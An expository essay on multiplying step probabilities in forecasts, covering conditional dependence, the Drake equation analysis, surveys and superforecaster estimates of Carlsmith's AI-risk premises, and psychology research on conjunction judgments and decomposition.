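One plausible explanation is that people imagine a surprising event without revising their other beliefs. If the developer suspects that the mayor is hostile, she may imagine getting the first permit through a clerk's mistake, so her estimate of the chance of getting the second barely changes. If she actually received the first permit, she would wonder why and soon consider that the mayor might be friendly.

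She can check for this by asking whether her present estimate for the second permit, given the first, equals the average of the estimates she would expect to hold after the first permit arrived. If she can tell that she would then say 80%, she should write 80% now. When the permit actually arrives, she also learns details she hadn't imagined, such as how narrow the decision was, so a difference in one case doesn't prove a mistake. But some of those details should be discouraging, so if real successes nearly always leave her more hopeful than she had predicted, her conditional probabilities were too low.

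In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defended a chain that Yudkowsky had attacked, his own estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can revive them. He pointed out that all his probabilities were conditional. His figure for the cryonics company going bankrupt, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also judged it unlikely that simulating a frozen brain would be too expensive, because a civilisation able to scan one would probably have very cheap computers. Still, he granted that it is really hard to fully take in an imagined series of successes, and he considered this a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

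The problem can be exaggerated. One commentator put the chance of not underestimating the first step of a chain at 90%, and the chances for the next five at 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50%, because conditional judgments get harder. The product is 8%, so he concluded that a six-step forecast is too low at least nine times in ten. But his argument is itself a chain, with the usual weaknesses. Someone who conditions properly at step two will probably do so at step three, and a forecast with one step too low can still be right if another is too high.

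### Assumptions that several steps share

In the permit example, a single fact, the mayor's attitude, drives all six steps. In a real forecast, the common element may be a general belief that the forecaster has never written down. One critic of chain forecasts considers this a bigger source of error than missing routes, and uses Carlsmith's premises as an example. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will think it more likely both that safe systems are much harder to build and that a system seeking power will get all of it. Someone who thinks that strong incentives overcome caution will expect companies both to build the systems and to deploy dangerous ones.

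Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI develops in sudden jumps, and that the two premises Carlsmith put at 40% would each have a probability of 60% with jumps and 20% without them. Each premise still has a 40% probability on its own. But if the earlier one is true, the probability of jumps rises to 75%, which raises the probability of the later one to 50%. If Carlsmith had overlooked this, correcting it would raise his total from 5.1% to 6.4%. This error would be far smaller than the developer's, because only two steps share the assumption and it affects each of them less. The error would be larger if the steps shared several assumptions, or one that affected them more.

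The critic also looked for the pattern in the probabilities given by reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The correlations between their answers were mostly positive, meaning that a reviewer who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. The critic warned that this sample deserves almost no trust, because there were only about ten sets of estimates and the correlations are not independent, as they come from the same few people. A single reviewer who was optimistic about everything could make most of them positive. A reader of the reviews noticed that one person gave two of the three lowest numbers in the table.

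Even a large and reliable correlation between reviewers would not show that any of them had failed to condition, because each may have given conditional probabilities that fit his own view perfectly. The correlation matters to someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. She is in the same position as the developer, but unsure about reviewers instead of mayors, and an early success should make her trust the reviewers who expected it more.

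### A rival who keeps being right

This leads to an argument from deference. People often estimate a probability because somebody else has given a very different one. If the first three steps then happen, that is evidence for the rival's view over their own, even if they never understand why the rival was right. The critic compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. He should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday, even though his reasons for the four trades were unrelated.

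Suppose a forecaster gives each of six steps a 50% probability, a rival gives each 90%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival's figures are right. Multiplying her own figures gives 1.6%, but her probability for the outcome should be 0.8 × 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.531, or about 12%. If the first three steps succeed, her probability that the rival is right should rise to 59%, and her probability for the fourth step to 74%. Even if she had initially given the rival only a 5% chance of being right, her probability for the outcome would be 4.1%, more than twice what her own figures give.

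The argument works only if the forecaster and her rival disagreed about the steps that have happened. If both had given the first step 97%, its success would be no evidence of who is right about the next one. It also matters why the rival did well. The trader faces the same well-informed market every day, so his three losses are good evidence about the fourth trade. But someone who predicts success for everything will also have a perfect record in any chain that has got halfway, and such a person can usually be found. The forecaster therefore has to decide how much she trusts the rival before looking at the record.

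The critic also offers a mathematical version, about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners whose probabilities no practical betting strategy can exploit without limit. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements, and such a reasoner assumes all the earlier ones are true, its confidence in the next one eventually approaches certainty. But this result only describes the long run. It doesn't establish how many successes are enough to justify trust, and a chain of six steps may be much too short.

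### Steps that have to wait for each other

Dependence can also make a naive product too high, especially when there is a deadline. For example, two steps might each have a 50% chance of happening within twenty years once work on it begins, with the chance per year staying constant until the step happens. If work on both can start today and they are independent, the chance that both happen within twenty years is 25%. If work on the second can start only after the first is finished, the chance is 15%.

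The reason is that the first step uses up part of the time. When it does succeed within the twenty years, it takes almost nine of them on average, and the second step then has a 31% chance instead of 50%. For the exact figure, one can calculate the chance of getting through fewer than two steps. With a rate of r a year and T years available:

P(both in time) = 1 − e^(−rT) × (1 + rT)

If each step has a 50% chance of happening in twenty years, rT is 0.693 and e^(−rT) is 0.5, so the chance of completing two steps in a row is 1 − 0.5 × 1.693 = 0.153, or 15.3%. For three steps in a row the chance falls to 3.3%, whereas multiplying three 50% chances together gives 12.5%.

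An early step's success can raise the estimated probability of later steps, while the time it took can lower their chance of finishing by a deadline. Suppose it is equally likely that the pace of work is fast, with every step having a 90% chance of success within twenty years of its own start, or slow, with every step having a 10% chance. A quick first success then suggests that the pace is fast, but it also leaves less time for the remaining steps.

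| | Both steps can start now | The second waits for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Each step has a 50% chance | 25% | 15% |
| Both have 90% or both have 10%, with equal probability | 41% | 34% |

With these numbers, the evidence about the pace raises the probability more than the lost time lowers it, so the answer is 34%, above the naive 25%. A smaller difference between the fast and slow cases would put it below 25%. So knowing that two steps depend on each other isn't enough to tell whether a forecast is too low or too high. In the forecast of transformative AGI by 2043, for example, an early breakthrough in algorithms would leave more time for training and would also suggest that the field was moving faster than expected.

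### Distributions in the Drake equation

The developer's uncertainty about the mayor is really uncertainty about a probability: each permit has a chance of 90% or 10%, and she doesn't know which. The best-known study of what such uncertainty does to a long product is about extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations, given how many stars there are. The usual tool for estimating how many civilisations to expect is the Drake equation:

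N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, and R is the number of stars that form there each year. The factors between R and L are, in order, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the share of those planets on which life appears, the share of these on which life becomes intelligent, and the share of intelligent civilisations that can be detected. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

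Most people who use the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this practice creates the paradox. In their hypothetical example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and their product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws the nine values at random many times, the galaxy has no intelligent life in 21.45% of the draws.

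Both calculations give a one in a billion chance of life at one particular star and an average of 100 inhabited stars. But in the second, the actual number is more likely to be far from 100, because all the stars share the same nine unknown values, as the six departments share a mayor. If several of the values are very low, life is improbable everywhere at once, and if they are high, the galaxy has far more than 100 inhabited stars.

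Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the real equation in two ways. They first recombined published estimates of each factor at random, so that one author's figure for planets might go with another's figure for life. They then chose their own distribution for each factor, based on what they thought scientists know about it.

| Source of the distributions | Average N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ |
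|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own judgment | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

They take an N below 1 to mean that humanity is probably alone in the galaxy, and an N below 10⁻¹⁰ to mean that it is probably alone in the observable universe. A few combinations of high values give enormous numbers, which raise the averages to tens of millions. An average N of 27 million is therefore compatible with a better-than-even chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty.

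Nearly all of this comes from one factor, the share of habitable planets on which life appears. The authors centred the rate on one origin of life per planet, which is optimistic, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This puts about 42% of the probability on rates below one in ten billion. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still found a 41% chance that N is below 1. The conclusion therefore depends on whether biologists know so little about the origin of life. The authors gave reasons for thinking so, including the huge range of possible reaction rates and volumes of suitable chemicals, but a much narrower range would give a smaller chance of an empty galaxy.

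They also assumed that the factors are uncorrelated. This could be false if life spreads from planet to planet or if gamma-ray bursts sterilise whole regions, but they tested both possibilities and found only modest effects.

The same calculation shows which estimates to revise when the outcome of a chain is not observed. The absence of any sign of other civilisations should lower the estimate of every factor, but especially the most uncertain ones. Sandberg and colleagues found that the median estimate of the share of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which observations they used, while the median estimate of how long civilisations last fell by at most half. They concluded that the absence of signs is only very weak evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves.

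### When the spread of values matters

Chain arguments usually ask about a single event, such as one nomination or one catastrophe. That question resembles the chance of life at one star more than the chance of an empty galaxy. If the forecaster's uncertainty about each step is independent of her uncertainty about the others, then

average of (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = average of p₁ × average of p₂ × … × average of pₙ

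so replacing each number by a distribution with the same average leaves the answer as it was. The answer rises if the uncertainties go together, as they did with the mayor. It also changes if the original numbers weren't averages. A forecaster may write down 60% as the most likely value although she suspects that the true figure could be close to zero. Once she takes this suspicion into account, her average might be 50%, and that is the number to multiply.

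The spread does matter when the same unknown probability applies many times. Suppose houses in an area have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year. If every house had that same risk, the chance of a given house having at least one fire in five years would be 41%. But suppose a bad electrician wired about 18% of the houses, which have a 50% risk each year, while the others have a 1% risk. The chance of a fire in a randomly chosen house in the first year is still 10%, but the chance of at least one in five years is only about 22%, because the fires happen mostly in the same houses.

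### A survey of Carlsmith's premises

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates applied the method to Carlsmith's chain. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is developed. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises to this question by assuming that AGI exists and counting only catastrophes from AI that escapes human control. Bates then asked readers of three online forums for the probability of each of six steps, and 42 people replied. Their average answers ranged from 97% that there would be strong incentives to build the systems to 57% that the systems would go on to disempower humanity.

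Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen respondent. About half came out below 3%, and roughly one in 20 came out at 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. Bates wrote that the AI risk community had been systematically overestimating the danger.

The reduction depends on the kind of average. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root (for n answers), and converts the result back to a probability. This gives great weight to probabilities near zero. A single answer of 0% would make the result zero regardless of the other answers, so Bates had to change such answers to 1%.

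When Bates, under the name Froolow, posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Dissolving AI Risk*, readers asked for other summaries of the same data. The table compares these summaries.

| What the calculation averages | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to a direct question about catastrophe (geometric mean of odds) | 23.2% |
| Answers to each step (geometric mean of odds), then multiplied | 18.7% |
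| Each respondent's own product (ordinary average) | 17.3% |
| Answers to each step (ordinary average), then multiplied | 9.74% |
| The 5,000 artificial forecasts (ordinary average) | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own product (geometric mean of odds) | 2.3% |
| The 5,000 artificial forecasts (geometric mean of odds) | 1.6% |

The figures of 9.74% and 9.65% are nearly the same, as the formula for independent uncertainties predicts. One reader remarked that the 5,000 simulations were unnecessary for finding this number. The further fall to 1.6% comes entirely from summarising the simulations with the geometric mean of odds.

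A reader who worked at the foundation behind the fund argued that the geometric mean of odds is the wrong average for a bet. Suppose the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a win pays $80 while a loss costs $20. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and anyone who relied on that figure would refuse the bet. Another reader pointed out that 7.6% of the artificial forecasts put the risk above 35%. If, as the essay suggested, this means a 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk that high, those worlds alone would contribute at least 2.7% to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure for all worlds together.

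Bates replied that both averages can plausibly be defended and that the distribution matters more than any summary of it. Several readers agreed that the geometric mean of odds can be a good way to combine the forecasts of equally well-informed people. But that rule is for reaching a shared estimate from a group. Once someone has her own probabilities for being in various worlds, her probability for the event is the ordinary average of its probability across those worlds. On that reading, the survey's answer is at least 9.7%, and the fund hardly needs to change its 15% figure.

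The low figure also depended on a small number of answers. After a reader suggested leaving out extreme responses, Bates removed the lowest tenth, and the 1.6% rose to about 7%. Bates counted nineteen answers below 10%. They came from only ten of the 42 respondents, and five of those people gave fourteen of them. If the low answers had been spread randomly among the respondents, probably no one would have given three or more, but three people did.

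This clustering is the dependence that the critic looked for among Carlsmith's reviewers, in a larger sample. Drawing each answer from a different person removes it. One reader imagined two experts, Aida, who gives each of six stages 10%, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's answers multiply to one in a million and Bjorn's to 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. If their answers are shuffled, each stage averages 54.5% and the product is 2.6%. In the survey, the products of respondents' own answers averaged 17.3%, and the products of shuffled answers averaged 9.65%. Gaps in the data may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from people who were optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

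Bates admitted in the contest essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and later called this the strongest argument against using it on AI risk. But Bates judged that dependence had lowered the result by about half at most, which seemed tolerable when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten.

The source of the dependence determines whether to keep or remove it. If some respondents understand the situation better than others, each respondent's answers should be kept together, and 17.3% is the better figure. If respondents are just optimistic or pessimistic by temperament, this distorts all six of their answers, and averaging each question across the group before multiplying removes some of the distortion. The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

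Bates mainly recommended finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, since each calls for different precautions. A homeowner should replace bad wiring but can save the money if the wiring is sound. In that example, the owner can investigate which is the case by asking about the electrician. A 10% risk can be split into equal chances of 1% and 19%, or into a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%, but these splits are useful only if they correspond to something people can discover. One respondent may give a step 50% because he thinks its outcome is pure chance, and another because he thinks the problem is either very easy or very hard and doesn't know which. Only the second has a reason to pay for research into which it is, but both would have written 50% in the survey.

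## How people put numbers on steps, and whether splitting a forecast helps

Critics of chain arguments say that multiplying estimates for each step gives answers that are too low. Yet psychologists have found that people who judge a combination of events as a whole tend to rate it too high, sometimes higher than one of its parts. Both can be true because people tend to state probabilities that are too close to the middle. They understate the likely steps, which makes the product too low, and overstate an unlikely combination when they judge it as a whole.

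One set of answers about the weather shows both effects. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018), a review of such experiments, reports the median estimates of 150 people asked about an overcast November day in Seattle. They were 21% for rain, 14% for a temperature that stays below 38°F (about 3°C), and 18% for both. The 14% and the 18% can't both be right, since every cold and rainy day is a cold day. The median estimate for cold weather if it rains was 12%. Multiplying this by the 21% for rain gives only 2.5% for both, about a seventh of the direct estimate. To match the direct estimate, the chance of cold weather if it rains would have to be 86%.

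### Combinations that seem likelier than their parts

The best-known experiment of this kind is about Linda, an invented woman of 31. She is outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In a direct choice, 85% of 142 people picked the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy because it rates a conjunction, in which two things are both true, as more likely than one of them alone.

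Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judged by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so the longer statement fits her better even though it is less probable. People make the same mistake about forecasts. They rated a rise in cigarette tax together with a fall in smoking as more likely than a fall in smoking. Perhaps the tax gave them a reason for the fall that they hadn't thought of themselves. A chain told as a story, with each step causing the next, may seem likely for the same reason.

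The wording of the Linda question probably explains some of the 85%. When the other option mentions feminism, people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) describes later experiments that listed "bank teller who is not a feminist" as a third option or asked people to bet instead of mentioning probability. The share who made the mistake fell to between 10% and 50%. The share was typically between 20% and 40% when experimenters asked how many women out of a group like Linda would fit each statement. The evidence on wording is mixed, since Busemeyer and colleagues cite a study in which the rate stayed high with the third option listed. They also report that physicians make the mistake, and that people still make it when paid for correct answers.

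How much people overestimate the probability of a combination depends on its parts. The table gives average judgments from experiments that Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen published in 1991, with the product of the two single judgments added for comparison.

| The two events | One event | The other event | Both, judged directly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 28% | 19% | 18% | 5% |
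| One likely, one unlikely | 77% | 23% | 38% | 18% |
| Both likely | 76% | 69% | 67% | 52% |

Only the 38% is certainly a mistake, because it exceeds the 23% for one of the parts. The 18% and the 67% are possible if the events nearly always occur together, so multiplying, which assumes independence, doesn't necessarily give a better answer. In all three cases, though, people who judged the combination directly gave a higher figure than multiplying would have given.

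Resemblance can't be the whole explanation. People still often committed the fallacy when Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about imaginary aliens, for whom nobody has a stereotype, and when a question combined statements about two unrelated people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist.

### Random errors that push estimates towards the middle

Costello and Watts offer a simpler explanation, in which people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. They assume that someone judges how likely an event is by counting remembered cases, and that she misreads each memory with a small probability d. If she remembers 100 days, of which 95 were cloudy, and d is 0.1, she will on average misread 9.5 of the cloudy days as clear and half of one clear day as cloudy. She therefore counts 86 cloudy days. In general, if p is the probability she would state without errors,

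average stated probability = (1 − 2d) × p + d

A cloudy day is as likely to be misread as a clear one, but there are more cloudy days, so the count of cloudy days comes out too low. For an event with a probability below 50%, the count comes out too high, and at exactly 50% the errors cancel.

The conjunction fallacy follows if the stated figures also vary from one occasion to the next. Nearly any bank teller who fits Linda's description would be a feminist, so the probability that she is a bank teller is only slightly higher than the probability that she is a feminist bank teller, and random variation will often reverse their order. In the model this can happen at most half the time, so Costello and Watts attribute the rates above 80% to features of the original experiment.

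Costello and Watts tested the model on estimates of Irish weather. For any two events, their separate probabilities add up to the same total as the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one does. If all four estimates contain the same kind of error, the errors should cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. In data from 83 people, the two totals differed on average by less than one percentage point, although the same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases. In a second experiment, with 66 people, the difference was 3.9 points. The average came close to zero only when Costello and Watts combined this result with another comparison that was off by 3.8 points in the opposite direction.

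Other sums in the second experiment leave one error uncancelled. For example, probability theory requires the estimates for "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" to add up to the estimate for "cold", but the model predicts that they will exceed it by d on average. Four sums of this type gave averages between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two sums with a double error averaged about 51 points, close to twice as much. People whose answers implied more noise also committed the fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. This counts against a rival theory in which people average the probabilities of the parts and noise sometimes hides the mistake, which would make the fallacy less common among noisier people.

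### What the noise does to a chain

If d is 0.1, someone who should say 95% for each of ten steps will say 86% on average, and her product will be 22% instead of 60%. But the same noise inflates the product of a chain of unlikely steps. If three steps should each be 10%, she will say 18% on average, and the product will rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The next table compares these products with direct estimates, assuming she judges the whole outcome with the same error rate as a single step.

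| Chain | Correct answer | Product of the stated steps | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 95% | 60% | 22% | 58% |
| Ten steps at 80% | 11% | 5% | 19% |
| Six steps at 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Three steps at 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |

With ten steps at 80%, the critics and the psychologists are both right, because the product is less than half the correct answer and the direct estimate is nearly twice the correct answer. With ten very likely steps, the direct estimate is far better. With three unlikely steps, the product is six times too high, but the direct estimate is a hundred times too high. So multiplying does not always underestimate, at least for this source of error, and which method is more accurate depends on whether the steps are likely or unlikely.

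Noise of this kind would not have affected Nate Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination, because he gave each stage 50%. It would have had little effect on Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI either. Subtracting d from each figure and dividing by 1 − 2d reverses the formula. With d at 0.1, his premises at 65% and 80% rise to 69% and 87.5%, while the two at 40% fall to 37.5%. If his last premise stays at 95%, the product rises from 5.1% to 5.5%.

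The formula cannot produce the probability he gave his last premise, so that number has to stay unchanged. With d at 0.1, the average stated probability can never be above 90%. With the 25% error rate that Costello and Watts found for weather, the limit is 75%, and ten steps that should each be 95% would yield only 4%. Students who answer dozens of questions about wind and frost in one sitting probably give noisier estimates than someone who spends months on six premises. Costello and Watts also limit their model to unconditional probabilities, whereas the steps of a chain are conditional on each other. The table therefore shows how a modest lean towards the middle builds up over many steps, but it is not suitable for correcting a particular forecast.

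### Splitting the estimate of a quantity

In most experiments on splitting, or decomposition, people estimate quantities instead of probabilities. To predict a company's sales, for instance, a forecaster can multiply the size of the market by the company's share of it. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided 151 people at random into two groups. One group estimated quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in 1970, and the other estimated their parts. Splitting improved the answers, especially on questions people knew little about.

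Later work found that splitting can also make estimates worse. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten problems to 280 people, some of whom answered directly while others estimated parts. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. The table shows typical errors for seven of the problems.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
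|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world in a year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made the answers worse for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected it to help with large, uncertain quantities, because people have little feeling for such numbers. Their example, from their own field, was the 1975 paper, which misprinted 66.5 million cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion. Its authors missed the mistake in proofreading, and other papers repeated the number unquestioned.

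Splitting works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The question about Argentine immigrants failed this condition because people disagreed as much about each part as about the total. The errors in the parts should also not go in the same direction. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), a review of the method, MacGregor warns that multiplying makes an estimate especially sensitive to correlated errors, and says splitting is most useful for highly uncertain quantities.

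The same reasoning might apply to very small probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small numbers, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year (which they put at one in 100 million), just as people underestimate very large ones. If they were right, splitting should help most with outcomes that really are extremely unlikely. But none of their ten problems asked for a probability, so this remains a guess.

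*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found no significant benefit from splitting, even for quantities. People gave a best guess and a range, including a value they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Some answered directly, some estimated parts that the experimenters had chosen, and others chose the parts themselves. The best guesses were about equally accurate in all three groups, and so were the ranges. But direct estimates tended to be too low, with the truth often above the top of the range, while split estimates tended to be too high, with the truth often below the bottom.

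This is the opposite of what critics say about multiplied probabilities. One reason may be that probabilities can't exceed 100%, while many quantities have no such ceiling. Someone who estimates the number of cars in a country can be ten times too high as easily as ten times too low. Someone who should give a step 95% can be at most five points too high, but up to 95 points too low. Results about sales and wheat are therefore weak evidence about chain arguments, whichever side they support.

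### Splitting the estimate of a probability

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) came closer to testing a chain argument in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound events, in which several things have to happen. They then calculated a second forecast of each compound event by combining the unconditional and conditional probabilities that the same people gave for its parts.

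The built-up forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and they have good resolution if they give clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Wright and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectations, that people forecast compound events directly about as well as simple ones. They concluded that untrained forecasters may do as well by judging a complex event as a whole. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but it doesn't support the view that splitting is much better or much worse.

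A more favourable result comes from *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, which reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. The students did not multiply along a chain. They used a related event B to split the question about A into cases:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

Answers built this way were more accurate than direct answers, and more consistent when the students took the test again. The study suggests that combining several judgments reduces random error. For example, suppose a student thinks that B has a 50% chance, and that A has a 70% chance with B and a 30% chance without it. If each of these three judgments is typically off by ten percentage points, and the errors are independent, the combined answer for A is typically off by about eight.

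How much splitting helps depends on how the formula combines the judgments. Here the answer is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so an error in one counts only in part, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives theoretically how much random error a split estimate will contain, given the characteristics of its parts. Splitting can reduce random error without reducing bias, however. If a forecaster sets the probability of every likely step too low, all the errors in her product go in the same direction, and adding steps makes the overall error worse.

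Splitting a question into cases also covers what happens if B fails, which a chain leaves out. So the students' results support breaking up a question, but they don't show that multiplying the probabilities of a list of requirements works.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for research on forecasting yes-or-no questions by multiplying the probabilities of their steps, and found only quite weak evidence that splitting improves forecasts. A reader replied that the evidence against splitting was equally weak, but the essay's author considered the conceptual arguments against multiplying decent evidence. The essay quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how few studies had compared split forecasts with whole ones. The successes in that review mostly involved data over time, such as separating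 a trend from seasonal changes, which has little in common with the steps to a nomination. The review also repeats Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people.

The essay proposes a small experiment. Four forecasters would spend twenty minutes on each question, choosing at random whether to split it, and could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. That would be enough to detect only large errors. If 35 chain forecasts each said 2% and the true chance was 10%, at least one of the events would happen with 97.5% probability. If the true chance was 4%, there would still be a 24% chance that none happened, and one or two events would not be surprising even if 2% was correct. The questions would also have to resolve soon.

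Equal time matters because people who split a question usually think about it for longer, as a reader pointed out about an earlier version, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. Without a time limit, experimenters could credit the multiplication with an improvement that came from the extra thought. Another reader had the reverse worry, that fixed sub-questions might use up time a forecaster would have spent on parts she had chosen herself and that suited her way of thinking.

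*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in an autumn 2025 tournament, the top five AI forecasting systems with scaffolding (extra software that organises a language model's work) beat the corresponding models without it by 5 to 11 points per question. The comparison covers all the scaffolding, so it doesn't show whether splitting questions contributed to the gain.

AI forecasting systems use chain reasoning in their explanations. In an example from *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, citing a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements". Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that a single developer, Intercept, did not plan to sell its product for at least five to seven years. The number of viruses would be a problem for anyone trying to reduce infections, but Intercept's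 schedule is decisive only if nobody else can reduce them. The forecast can't be scored until 2040.

None of these studies scored long chains about events decades away. The method has no track record on forecasts like Carlsmith's and the one about transformative AGI.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

When people estimate both the steps and the outcome, we can still check whether their answers are consistent. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in predicting world events, about Carlsmith's six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives their median answers from May 2023 beside his own.

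| Premise, each assuming the ones above | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do serious damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
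| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much less worried about the second. Their overall estimate was about five times the product of their median estimates for the individual steps. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, with the product too low and the overall estimate reflecting what they really believed, though there are at least two other explanations.

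The direct estimate may be the wrong one. If a superforecaster's considered answer was 0.2%, an error rate of 1% in the noise model would turn it into a stated 1.2%. People can't easily distinguish 0.2% from 1% by intuition, and a cautious person might well choose the rounder number. The superforecasters don't seem to have avoided low figures for single steps, since their median for humanity losing power was 5%. Noise would tend to make that figure too high, which would make the product too high as well.

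It is also possible that every superforecaster multiplied correctly. For example, if Ann gives two steps 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cleo gives both 10%, their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and these medians multiply to 1%. The ninefold gap comes from taking medians before multiplying. With other answers the gap can go the other way, so only comparing each person's own figures would show a conflict between the two methods.

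In its survey, Good Judgment explained the worry about multiplying the probabilities of many premises, then asked each forecaster whether the product differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. This is a better test than comparing medians, although someone who has just calculated a product may find it hard to ignore when giving a direct estimate.

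Their answers to other questions show how much the wording matters. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of the probabilities for the six premises. The shorter chain allows 130 more years and doesn't require Carlsmith's particular sequence of events, so it should give a higher number, though how much higher is unclear. The 40% for AGI also seems inconsistent with the 80% for the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. He noted that the two definitions differ, so the answers are technically compatible, but left open whether that difference justifies such a large gap.

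Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was, and the arguments in the reviews had not persuaded him. He also saw the last premise as largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record gives little authority.

### Whether to multiply at all

Yudkowsky's advice was to stop making forecasts this way. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had used as a bad example, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that the method is probably good in general. Someone who estimates something large and uncertain all at once has little to base the number on. Working through the steps makes them think about each one, and Kaufman thought it protects against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go more smoothly than similar projects usually do.

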